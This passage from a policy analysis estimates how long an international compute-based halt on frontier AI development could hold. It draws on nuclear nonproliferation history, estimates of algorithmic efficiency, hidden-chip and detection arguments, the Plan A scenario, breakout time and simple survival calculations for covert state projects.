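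In other respects the embargo's goal is easier to meet than a halt's, because the embargo succeeds if China is merely behind, while a halt fails as soon as one project exceeds the limit. Chinese firms with a sixteenth of America's computing power have repeatedly trained models above the 10^24 FLOP that the MIRI draft would allow, and training Kimi K2.5 took almost six times that. Making computing power scarce would therefore not be enough to enforce a halt, and whether it held would depend on how few chips a covert project could hide.

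A joint regime also needs both governments to want it. According to El Financiero's article, neither Washington nor Beijing seems ready to slow down, although several American companies now favour it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, which makes tighter export controls a condition for pausing. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the demand for a larger lead comes more from fear of China than from measurements. If so, a wider lead would not bring a slowdown closer.

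## Where does AI differ from nuclear weapons in ways that change the delay?

A joint halt would last only while covert projects could not hide enough chips to build the prohibited system, and the number of chips they need falls every year. A nuclear bomb, by contrast, still needs nearly as much fissile material as it did in 1945, and making that material has become cheaper only slowly. The estimated cost of a small centrifuge plant fell about sixteenfold between 1964 and 2014, or around 6 per cent a year. By the slowest of the main estimates, the computing needed for a given AI capability falls sixteenfold in two and a half years. This difference probably shortens the time a halt could hold more than any other.

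### Three estimates of the compute efficiency gain

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard samples of text. They used a formula that relates a model's errors to its size and the amount of its training data, with added terms that let both count for more each year. They estimated that the computing needed for equal accuracy halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long phase in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out later steps such as training a model to reason before it answers.

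*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computing needed to train an AI model to a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The paper places 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 tests, and relates capability C to training FLOP F by the formula C = k × ln F + b, where b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. It estimates k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the members of a family share a training method and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, which gives an annual factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 family a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1, meaning no gain, to 50.

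MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests, it measures how fast the least training compute used to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gave almost 60. Estimates for individual scores ranged from 2 to 30,000, because some of the trend lines pass through only two or three models. The paper's best guess is 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

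| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Time to halve | Counts learning from stronger models? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Computing needed to predict text equally well | 3× | 8 months | Hardly |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Progress at the frontier that extra computing does not explain | 6× | 5 months | Tries not to |
| MIRI, 2025 | Cheapest way to match a score that someone has already reached | 16× to 60× | 2 to 3 months | Yes |

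The first two rows are about how much better software makes the leading models, and the last is about how few resources followers need to repeat what a leader has done. Followers have an easier task because they know the result is possible and can train on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's ability with 3 per cent of its training compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also allows for the possibility that progress is faster at reducing the resources needed for existing capabilities than at reaching new ones.

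A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called the method unreliable and pointed out that developers increasingly tune models to the tests, but made a forecast similar to the author's. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, almost four times MIRI's proposed limit. The author predicted that a year later someone would match its score with 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the critic predicted 3 × 10^23. Both figures are well below the limit.

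### What a ban on research might change

These rates all come from years when computing, staff and spending grew quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that AI laboratories' workforce has grown by about 140 per cent a year since ChatGPT appeared. A halt would stop that growth, and there is some evidence that efficiency gains would then slow sharply.

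Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year, with a range from 2 to 50, but explains why such a number looks suspicious. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly progress implies a millionfold improvement between two models whose algorithms are fairly similar. Better training data may explain much of that improvement. Another possible explanation is that some improvements help large training runs far more than small ones.

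*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested the second idea by training the LSTM, an older kind of network, alongside the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The modern Transformer was about six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 gives more than 20,000, but this is a long extrapolation, since the largest experiments used about 10^18. If it holds, developers got most of the gain by building bigger models with two or three old ideas. Of the 6,930-fold gain that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives for 2012 to 2023, a factor of about 2,700 depended on scale. The remaining factor of 2.6 amounts to about 9 per cent a year.

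For a halt, this is the most encouraging number in the literature, because the draft treaty would stop legal training runs from growing. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers with a fixed supply of computing might turn to making small runs more efficient, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data alone can improve models substantially. If a research ban mostly works, a yearly gain between 1.1 and 3 seems plausible, though nobody has measured it because nobody has tried such a ban.

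Limits on computing would not substitute for a research ban. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computing the original experiments took. A laboratory restricted to eight H100s could still have developed about half of them, and the MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 unmonitored. A quarter needed almost no computing. However, Barnett's count does not weight improvements by importance. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes University of Chicago work which found that the largest advances took a lot of computing to develop and confirm, so the improvements a small laboratory could still make may be the minor ones.

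MIRI proposes a list of approved methods. Monitored training runs could use algorithms that existed before the agreement, and inspectors would flag anything newer. MIRI calls this a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the old methods, and that secret research won't make 10^22 FLOP enough. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett thinks that without some limits on research, governments could restrain AI for no more than a few months. Those limits would be hard to enforce where states keep classified laboratories closed to inspectors. But recruiting for a secret project could reveal it, much as Soviet scientists became suspicious when American physicists stopped publishing in journals.

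Progress may also come in jumps. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72 per cent of the gains measured in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, on a logarithmic scale, with long periods of minor refinement before and after it. A halt could therefore look secure for years and then fail because one small group found a better architecture.

Hardware improves too. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. At that rate, it grows almost 58-fold in ten years. The draft treaty restricts research on AI chips partly for this reason, but ordinary computers would keep getting faster.

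### Chips that already exist

In August 1945 no country except the United States had enough fissile material for a bomb, and the Soviet Union spent most of the next four years getting some. A covert AI project could start with existing chips.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the combined memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips, meaning how fast they can move data to and from memory, at 70 million terabytes a second in March 2026. An H100 has about 3.35 terabytes a second, so the total equalled about 21 million H100s, though a comparison based on arithmetic speed would give a different number. If one chip in 20,000 went missing, the missing chips could form a cluster of about 1,000, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether intelligence services could find one that size. Smugglers have probably already taken far more chips than that into China. The total was also growing about fourfold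 a year, so each year of negotiation makes the search harder.

Barnett adds that governments might hoard chips if they expected a ban, or refuse to open military data centres to inspection. But most computing capacity sits in relatively few large sites, so most of it is easy to count.

Highly enriched uranium keeps more or less indefinitely, while chips wear out after some years of heavy use. If monitors tracked every new chip, a hidden stock of chips would shrink as old ones failed. Hidden chips would then shorten the holding time mostly in the early years of a halt, unless efficiency improved faster than the chips failed.

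### Models that fit on a disk

After Khan took centrifuge blueprints to Pakistan, the country still needed nine years to produce weapons-grade uranium. A stolen AI model, by contrast, is already finished. The parameters, or weights, of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief needs only a small cluster of computers to run them.

This removes most of the lag between the first violator and everyone else, so one success could spread within days instead of decades. It hardly changes how long the first violator takes, but weights from before the halt also give a violator a head start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed limit. Those models would still exist under a halt, and a government or a thief with a copy could build on one. The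 draft caps further training, but only honest users would obey the cap, and inspectors could not see a hidden cluster breaking it.

### More customers, fewer suppliers

A halt on AI would freeze what AI firms sell, whereas no company sells nuclear explosions, and governments could forbid bombs while allowing reactors. American cloud companies are on course to spend hundreds of billions of dollars this year. They would lobby against a ban as computer makers lobbied against the CoCom rules, with far more money at stake. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let the five nuclear powers keep their weapons, while an AI halt would require those in the lead to stop first.

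Cost does little to limit who could cheat. MIRI says that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, about a twentieth of the cost of Kemp's cheapest centrifuge plant. A company or a rich individual could afford that, though with current methods the run would probably produce nothing dangerous. The 10^24 limit is also strict by present standards. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for models with systemic risk at 10^25, and a California law reserves the term "frontier model" for those above 10^26. The draft would let existing models stay in use, which would meet some of the demand for AI but not the demand for better models.

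The supply of advanced chips favours a halt more than the supply of uranium favoured nuclear controls. General Groves's control of uranium weakened because the metal turned out to be common. Only a handful of firms can make advanced chips or the special memory and lithography machines they need, and Barnett notes that new ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature. Controls on new chips could therefore last longer than controls on uranium ore did, provided that they covered Chinese factories and included better checks on customers, because TSMC unknowingly supplied Huawei.

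### Finding the site

A data centre with 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts and, like the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, is hard to overlook. A cluster of 1,000 H100s draws about 1.4 megawatts, which is ordinary for a factory. It resembles a small centrifuge hall, and outsiders have done badly at finding those in Iran and North Korea.

Uranium enrichment sheds particles that inspectors can detect with a swab long after the work has stopped, but a chip that has trained a banned model looks like any other chip once somebody wipes its memory. Training on a few chips does expose a violator for longer, since 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. On balance, declared data centres are easier to watch than centrifuge plants, but hidden clusters are probably harder to find, and they determine how long a halt would hold.

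In Allison and Herzog's model, technologies that help states hide nuclear work improve smoothly, while detection methods improve in steps. Between steps, there are more and more cases in which nobody can be sure that inspectors would notice. An AI halt would have the same weakness if efficiency rose every month but the treaty's technical body lowered the cluster limit only every few years.

### AI that does the research

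Unlike a bomb, an AI system may help design its successor, and a halt would leave existing systems running. Barnett warns that once AI can automate AI research, interviewing and tracking human researchers would achieve far less. If Hymans is right that many states failed to build a bomb because their leaders mismanaged the scientists, a state that could run its researchers as software would avoid the problem that slowed Libya and perhaps Iraq.

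How much this shortens a halt depends on whether software can keep improving without more hardware. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, argues that if it can, hardware limits would become irrelevant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues the opposite case, that if most gains depend on scale, a new algorithm brings little until someone has the computing power to exploit it. The Epoch AI newsletter leans towards that view but still gives about a 15 per cent chance to something like a hundred-thousandfold gain in one year. A gain of that size would cut a 10^26 FLOP training run to 10^21 FLOP, which a legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 chips could finish in under a day.

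When a halt begins therefore matters a great deal. OpenAI has said it wants a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. A halt that started before such a system existed would only have to hold back human researchers, not automated ones as well.

### Discovering instead of copying

Almost every delay in the historical record is for a follower, building something that others had already built. The Soviet Union copied a plutonium bomb that had already worked, and Iran began with Khan's drawings. Under a halt there would be no finished superintelligence to copy, steal from or distil. A violator would also not know whether superintelligence could be built, and before 1945 the same doubt about the bomb kept governments from funding one. The fast catch-up rates that MIRI measured should therefore overstate a violator's speed, because those followers had a leader to learn from.

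The counterargument is that a violator would start close to superintelligence. The main methods are public, many strong models are free to download, and companies hold better ones. If the leading laboratories are a year from superintelligence when the halt begins, most of the necessary discoveries will already have been made. Supporters of this view can also point out that the United States, the only country in Hymans's table that truly had to discover how to build a bomb, was also the fastest to build one.

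That example is weaker than it looks, because one Manhattan Project enrichment plant alone employed about 12,000 people, and a hidden AI project could not work on that scale. The delay depends mainly on how far AI still is from superintelligence, which nobody knows. Guesses about how much computation superintelligence would take differ by a factor of at least 10,000. One commenter on MIRI's explanation of its limits thinks 10^20 FLOP might be enough, which a single H100 could perform in little more than a day, while MIRI is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little with today's methods. Having to discover the system lengthens the time a halt would hold, by months if only some engineering is missing and perhaps by decades if a major idea is missing.

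### How many failures a regime can survive

Nuclear nonproliferation can be considered a success even though nine states have nuclear weapons. By MIRI's argument, an AI halt would fail completely if it allowed even one superintelligence to be built, so an AI treaty that worked only as well as nuclear controls have could be a disaster.

Suppose that ten covert projects begin and that inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. They would typically stop nine, which would be an excellent record for nuclear weapons, but the chance that they stop all ten is only 35 per cent. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would require about a 99 per cent chance of stopping each project. Hymans's table shows the same effect in the time programmes took. South Africa took only five years, while the estimated median for programmes that began in 1970 or later was 29.

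The strict standard depends on the claim that the first superintelligence would be both decisive and beyond anyone's control. Someone who thinks that other states could contain a rogue system, or that a violator's first product would be only somewhat better than existing models, can accept a halt that some violators evade. Even on MIRI's view, governments would have a chance to stop a project they discovered before it was finished.

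A cheater would have much more to gain from AI than from nuclear weapons. A tenth nuclear state would gain a deterrent in a world that already has nine, while sole possession of an obedient superintelligence could bring dominance. If MIRI is right about the danger, though, the cheater would die along with everyone else, and a government that believed this would have no reason to try. A halt would therefore mainly have to stop those who think the danger is exaggerated, and they would also be the least likely to take precautions.

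## How long do existing analyses say a compute-based halt could hold?

A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated could defy a halt only if it had enough hidden chips and enough time to use them. Few researchers have estimated how long it would need, and most of them did so while arguing for an agreement they had designed.

The most detailed work comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) describes the United States and China slowing AI down together. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how it deals with hidden chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much later AI would reach certain abilities if the supply of computing power grew more slowly.

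| Arrangement | Estimate | Who made it | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States pauses alone | About 6 months until a Chinese company catches up | Scher and colleagues | Gaps between existing models |
| United States and China pause, but nobody enforces it elsewhere | A couple of years until the next developer catches up | Scher and colleagues | Gaps between existing models |
| Full MIRI agreement | "Potentially decades" | Scher and colleagues | How long safety work may take |
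| Plan A | Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 | AI Futures Project | A planned scenario |
| Project with 1.5% of the world's chips in hiding | More than a decade to a runaway improvement in AI | Astral Codex Ten, reporting the group's calculation | A model of AI progress |
| Plan A's agreement | 50% chance of breaking down or degrading within 10 years | One of Plan A's authors | Judgement |
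| Limits on computing while research continues | 15 to 30 years | A contributor to Plan A | Judgement |
| A company loses nine-tenths of its computing | Progress about 6 times slower | Plan A's authors | A model and a poll of AI researchers |
| OpenAI's computing grows more slowly from about 2028 | One milestone arrives 7 years later | Whitfill and colleagues | Trends from 2018 to 2025 |
| Limits set by "breakout time" | At least 2 to 3 years from violation to danger | A proposal of September 2026 | A target modelled on the Iran nuclear deal |

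Only the top two rows rest on measured lags, which show how far followers trail leaders. Most of the other figures come from models of AI progress or from personal judgement. The analyses use nuclear history mainly for the idea of breakout time and for examples of how treaties end.

### MIRI's three figures

Scher and colleagues took their figures of six months and a couple of years from a public ranking of existing models. Neither figure includes the unknown distance between frontier models and superintelligence, so a pause by the two leading countries might hold for longer than a couple of years even if no other country joined.

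The figure of "decades" describes how long governments may need to postpone superintelligence while researchers learn to build it safely. The paper does not calculate whether the agreement could hold off cheaters for that long. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They warn that each year of delay makes it more likely that AI systems will speed up AI research, chips will spread more widely, and the supply chain will have fewer bottlenecks.

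They also expect a model trained with 10^24 FLOP on the day an agreement starts to be more capable, possibly much more, than one trained with the same amount in 2025. At their rate of threefold improvement a year, training with 10^24 FLOP now achieves what took about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP when they published eleven months ago.

MIRI does not seem to have published a firmer number since. The closest is Barnett's warning in *The Closing Window* that, without some limits on research, governments could restrain AI for no more than a few months. The gap between a few months and several decades shows how much the MIRI proposal depends on stopping research as well as counting chips.

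### Plan A

Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast. It assumes that the American government makes only good decisions and that everyone else behaves as they normally would. In its scenario, companies would reach superintelligence in 2030 without the plan. Under the plan, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them into data centres that both countries can audit.

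Under Plan A, the two governments set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together, whereas the MIRI treaty freezes AI. Companies move quickly in the early 2030s and stop in the mid-2030s, when their systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Researchers then use those systems, under heavy guard, to work out how to make stronger ones safe. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen, a co-author, describes spreading development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

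The ten-year delay is therefore the authors' choice, not their estimate of when cheating would defeat the plan. One of them argues that a well-used five-year slowdown could reduce the danger more than ten years at a low level of capability, because researchers would learn little about the systems that matter during those ten years.

Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons for not waiting much longer than a decade or two. One is that agreements fall apart, and it gives two nuclear examples. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian long-range weapons, lasted a few decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. It is hard to predict from two such different lifetimes how long another agreement would last. Neither the START treaties nor the Iran deal had to prevent every violation to be useful.

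One Plan A author puts the chance that the agreement breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50 per cent. Another gives a 20 per cent chance that a covert project overtakes the legal ones or comes close enough to force them to act. If these risks were independent and the same every year, the agreement would have a 40 per cent chance of surviving ten years, and half of such agreements would fail within about seven and a half years. This is the closest thing to a published estimate of how long such an agreement would hold, although its failure would lead to a new race, not immediately to superintelligence.

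Governments would also have to adopt the plan first. The authors put the chance of this at 5 to 20 per cent, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with them. Even with the plan in place, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent.

### How many chips could a covert project hide?

Plan A estimates that investigators could find about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, with 1.5 per cent as a cautious upper figure for the share they would miss. Most chips are in very large data centres, and customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and other firms would lead to most of the rest. If China started diverting chips a year before the agreement, Plan A's median estimate is that it could hide about 0.5 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, with an 80 per cent interval of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent.

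The scenario assumes a hidden project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, against about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. Around half of those would be doing AI research and development, so the hidden project would have about one two-hundredth of the legal research capacity. The size of the hidden project is uncertain even within the group. Half a per cent of all 200 million would be a million, and a median estimate that circulated when the scenario came out was 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance of detection.

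The smuggling record makes 500,000 look plausible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is roughly a third of all the computing power in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of the smuggled H100-equivalents. The median is also about 3 per cent of the 21 million or so H100-equivalents that existed worldwide in early 2026, twice the share Plan A expects investigators to miss. But this comparison is harsh on Plan A, because Chinese authorities had no reason to look for smuggled chips, and a joint agreement would require them to declare any they knew about.

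The paper concludes with great confidence that nobody could still be hiding a project of that size by 2040, because it predicts better lie detectors and new ways to monitor computers without exposing private data. Even without those tools, it rates detection as very likely, though with less confidence.

Nuclear history gives mixed evidence on how long a hidden AI project could stay secret. Iran kept its enrichment work secret for about 15 years, and outsiders learned of North Korea's centrifuge hall when the government showed it to them. If hidden AI projects stayed secret for as long, many would have time to finish. But large AI projects may be harder to hide. A centrifuge hall can look like an ordinary factory, while 500,000 H100s would draw about 700 megawatts, as much as a large power station unit produces. A government could split the chips among 500 small sites, but it would then have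 to connect the sites and keep all of them secret.

A lack of computing power would not hold such a project back for long. At the speed assumed for the MIRI thresholds, it would pass 10^24 FLOP in about half an hour. In a year it could perform about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 30 times as much as the largest training runs known by early 2026. The claim that it would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence must therefore depend on its research being slow.

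### What a tenfold cut in computing does

Plan A models how much less computing power would slow research. It compares an AI company that loses 90% of the computing power it uses for experiments, automated researchers and training with one that loses none. Neither company's computing power grows afterwards.

In the model, a company's capability depends on its effective training compute, which is the total FLOP it has used for training, weighted by how good its software was at the time. Better software makes future training more valuable but does not improve training already done. If the cut applied to all past training, the company's best model would immediately lose nine-tenths of its value, even though the company still had it. If new software instead upgraded every past FLOP, the cut would have little effect on the company.

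With a fixed supply of computing, capability eventually grows as fast as software improves. Software improves more slowly when the company has fewer chips for experiments, and also when the easy improvements have gone. The company with fewer chips needs better software to reach the same capability, so it runs into harder problems sooner. The result reduces to a formula for the slowdown N after a tenfold cut:

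N = 10^((a + b) / (1 + b))

Here a measures how strongly research effort depends on computing, and b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If ideas get harder to find very quickly, N approaches 10. If they never get harder to find, N is 10^a, the direct loss of research effort. For example, if a is 0.6 and b is 0.8, the slowdown N is 6.

The group ran the model many times with different assumptions and got a median slowdown of about 6, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress. The next most important assumption, how much research depends on computing for experiments, comes from a poll of AI researchers. If anything, the model overstates the smaller company's progress, because it assumes the company never has to start a model again from scratch.

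The formula also gives a rough estimate for Plan A's hidden project. Suppose five leading companies equally share the 100 million H100-equivalents used for research. Each then has 20 million, and the hidden project has a fortieth of that. If the formula still holds for a cut that large, which nobody has tested, the project is about 18 times slower than a leader whose supply stays fixed, with a range from 7 to 28. If the leader would have needed one year to reach superintelligence, the project would need about 18 years.

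That is consistent with "more than a decade", but the covert project would not have to do all the work itself. One Plan A author estimates that if companies had to publish all their code and algorithms, as the plan prefers, about 38 per cent of legal progress would leak in a form that covert projects could use. Strict secrecy would cut this to about 7 per cent. If legal companies make the same progress in ten years and the leaks add to the covert project's own work, the 18 years fall to about 11 with full publication and about 16 with strict secrecy.

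The timing of a cut matters at least as much as its size. Using a similar model to study military strikes, an analyst found that destroying 90 per cent of the leading company's present and future computing, along with part of the chip supply chain, would delay superintelligence by about seven and a half years. The delay fell to six months if the attack came just before training would have finished.

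### When computing grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues studied a slowdown caused by financial limits rather than a treaty. They used the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon at 50 per cent reliability doubled about every seven months, while the computing power used for AI research also grew at a steady rate.

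The model links growth in the horizon to growth in compute. A longer horizon comes from more training compute or better algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. When both trends are steady, the horizon's growth rate must be proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon does too.

They tested one part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the models within each family differ mainly in the amount of training. A single relationship between compute and horizon explained about 91 per cent of the variation within families, or 95 per cent after they corrected for how efficiently each model used its compute. The gains seemed to level off among the largest models, and the authors do not consider the test decisive.

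They then replaced the old trend in OpenAI's computing with the company's spending projections, under which growth slows from about 2028. Systems that succeed at month-long tasks 50 per cent of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and systems that succeed 80 per cent of the time would arrive seven years later than on the old trend. The second delay is longer because the 80 per cent milestone comes later, so more of the wait falls in the period of slower growth.

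These delays are for cases where computing still grows, so a freeze should cause longer ones. In the model, a freeze would eventually end progress altogether. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. If computing were frozen and researchers added the same absolute amount of efficiency each year instead of multiplying it, algorithms after five years would be about 7 times as efficient as at the start, compared with about 525 times on the old trend.

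The result assumes that only computing limits research, so AI systems cannot speed up progress by supplying more labour. The paper acknowledges that this rules out a "software-only singularity", a runaway improvement on existing hardware. The model therefore does not cover a covert project that began late, with AI systems that could do much of the research. The paper's dates are also out of date. By METR's January 2026 figures, horizons had doubled about every three months since 2024, more than twice as fast as the trend the paper extended.

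### Breakout time

In nuclear diplomacy, breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it decided to. The 2015 Iran deal capped the country's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium so that this would take at least a year. A proposal written shortly before the American and Chinese presidents met in September 2026 applies the same idea to AI. Governments would set limits so that a skilled, well-funded team that broke the rules would need at least two to three years to build a dangerous system, meaning one that either improves itself without human help or could help someone cause a pandemic.

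The proposal aims for two to three years as a safety margin, to give confidence that the real figure is at least one year and that slow governments would have time to respond. A ban could allow stronger models and keep the same breakout time if it allowed fewer chips. If someone published a more efficient training method, the enforcing body would lower the permitted capability and might order companies to delete their best models.

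The proposal would begin with the deletion of GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models, because AI might otherwise be only a year or two from improving itself. Relying on deletion is a serious weakness, since, as Barnett points out, no state can prove that a model has been deleted.

Inspectors could also calculate Iran's breakout time by counting its centrifuges and weighing its uranium. Nobody can do the same for AI, because nobody knows how far existing models are from the dangerous ones. Even a margin that can be measured can disappear quickly. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and by 2022 American officials put Iran's breakout time at a few weeks.

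Breakout time is how long a violator would need to build the banned AI, which can differ from how long the agreement holds. An agreement with a two-year breakout time could hold for fifty years if inspectors noticed each violation and governments acted within two years, but it would hold for only two years if a project began on the first day and nobody noticed.

### Why critics expect a halt to fail sooner

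Most objections to these estimates are about algorithms. One critic who responded to the AI Futures Project announcement thinks limits on data centres would fail because researchers who can publish freely will probably find a method that works on modest hardware. This critic would limit advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearances and punish those who pass it on. A defender of Plan A replied that the plan includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

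Another participant raised a problem with secrecy. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any very efficient method and could then use it in secret. The critic accepted this, and thought extinction would still follow within three years of such a discovery. On that view, secrecy helps only by delaying the discovery.

Defenders answer that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing, so small groups could not get far. Evidence from Transformers and LSTMs supports roughly the same share, but that estimate is a long extrapolation from small experiments. If it is wrong and efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, 16 unmonitored H100s, which would be legal under the MIRI draft, could do in ten years what would take about 945,000 today. That is nearly twice the size of Plan A's hidden project.

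Another reader of Plan A pointed out that a human brain may perform around 10^15 operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves in practice. A project with half a million hidden chips would then have the raw capacity of half a million brains and lack only the right algorithm. A co-author of the scenario replied that sudden leaps using far less compute than the frontier have been rare, and that nothing in Plan A should make them more common. This is a legitimate base-rate argument, but it rests on a short history.

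A failed pause could also leave dozens of companies near the frontier instead of two or three, because followers would catch up with the leaders while it lasted. Plan A would make this worse by allowing companies to build far more chips. To counter this, it proposes putting American data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese ones in Canada. Neither the United States nor China could defend its data centres there, so each would destroy its own when the agreement ended to keep its rival from seizing them.

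A contributor from Lightcone, an organisation whose staff worked on Plan A for months, is more optimistic about a stricter approach. The contributor would heavily restrict the supply of computing, which would also slow improvements in algorithms, and thinks this would in many cases gain 15 to 30 years without further measures. The contributor gave no calculation for this estimate.

Such an approach would also make each hidden chip more useful. One of Plan A's authors notes that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage in a world with hundreds of millions of legal ones, but might gain a lot if governments had dismantled the chip industry. The MIRI treaty would have the same effect, because it would hold every legal developer at a fixed limit. Under a full halt, a covert project would not have to get ahead of companies that are still improving, as it would under Plan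 A, so its main obstacles would be the difficulty of the research and the risk of being found.

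## How many years do the historical rates imply for a halt?

Most published estimates of how long a halt could hold rest on judgement. The historical rates allow a more open calculation, in which anyone can change an input and see how the answer changes. One method counts how often nuclear weapons programmes succeeded, and the other measures how fast the computing needed for a given AI capability is falling. Both use assumed inputs, so their results are rough illustrations, not forecasts.

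### The wait for the first success

In Hymans's table, the programmes begun before 1970 had seven successes in 53 programme-years, or about 0.13 a year, and the later ones had three in 159, or about 0.019 a year.

Suppose that five governments or groups each start a secret AI project on the day a halt begins. Each has the same small chance of success every year, whatever happens to the others. In any short period, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about five times the chance for a single project. The expected wait for the first success is therefore

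t = 1 / (n × r)

where n is the number of projects and r is the success rate of one project. For five projects, t is about 1.5 years at the early rate and 10.6 years at the later one.

The halt ends when the first project succeeds. At the later rate, a single project would need 53 years on average, so each of the five could look unlikely to succeed and the halt would still probably fail within about a decade. The average of 10.6 years is longer than the typical wait because a few very long waits raise it. Half of such halts would fail within 7.3 years, and about 15 per cent would last at least 20 years.

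The 1.5-year estimate from the early rate cannot be right, because no programme in the table took less than three years. The estimate is too short because a constant rate assumes that a project is as likely to succeed in its first week as in any week of its tenth year. A better method is to draw five of the recorded durations at random and take the shortest. Most of the later programmes never succeeded, so their durations can be drawn from the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which accounts for unsuccessful programmes. The table below compares the two methods.

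| Projects starting together | Early rate, constant | Early programmes, recorded durations | Later rate, constant | Later programmes, recorded durations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.6 years | 7.6 years | 53 years | Too few successes to say |
| 2 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 26.5 | Over 20 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 10.6 | 14 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 7 |

If the rate is constant, doubling the number of projects always halves the wait. Using the recorded durations instead sets a minimum wait equal to the time the fastest programme took, which was three years in the early group and five in the later one.

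The later rate is based on only three successes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.004 to 0.055. With five projects, that range implies a wait of between 3.6 and 51 years.

Real projects would not be independent either. One stolen method could help all of them at once, as Khan's centrifuge designs did, and one missing idea could hold all of them back. If projects tend to succeed or fail together, five of them are equivalent to fewer than five independent ones, so the wait is longer.

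Neither rate clearly fits AI. The early rate comes mostly from major powers that nobody could stop, and the later one from generally poorer states that faced export controls and inspections. A government running a hidden AI project might be as capable as the early nuclear powers but watched much more closely, which would put its chances of success between the two rates.

### The falling requirement

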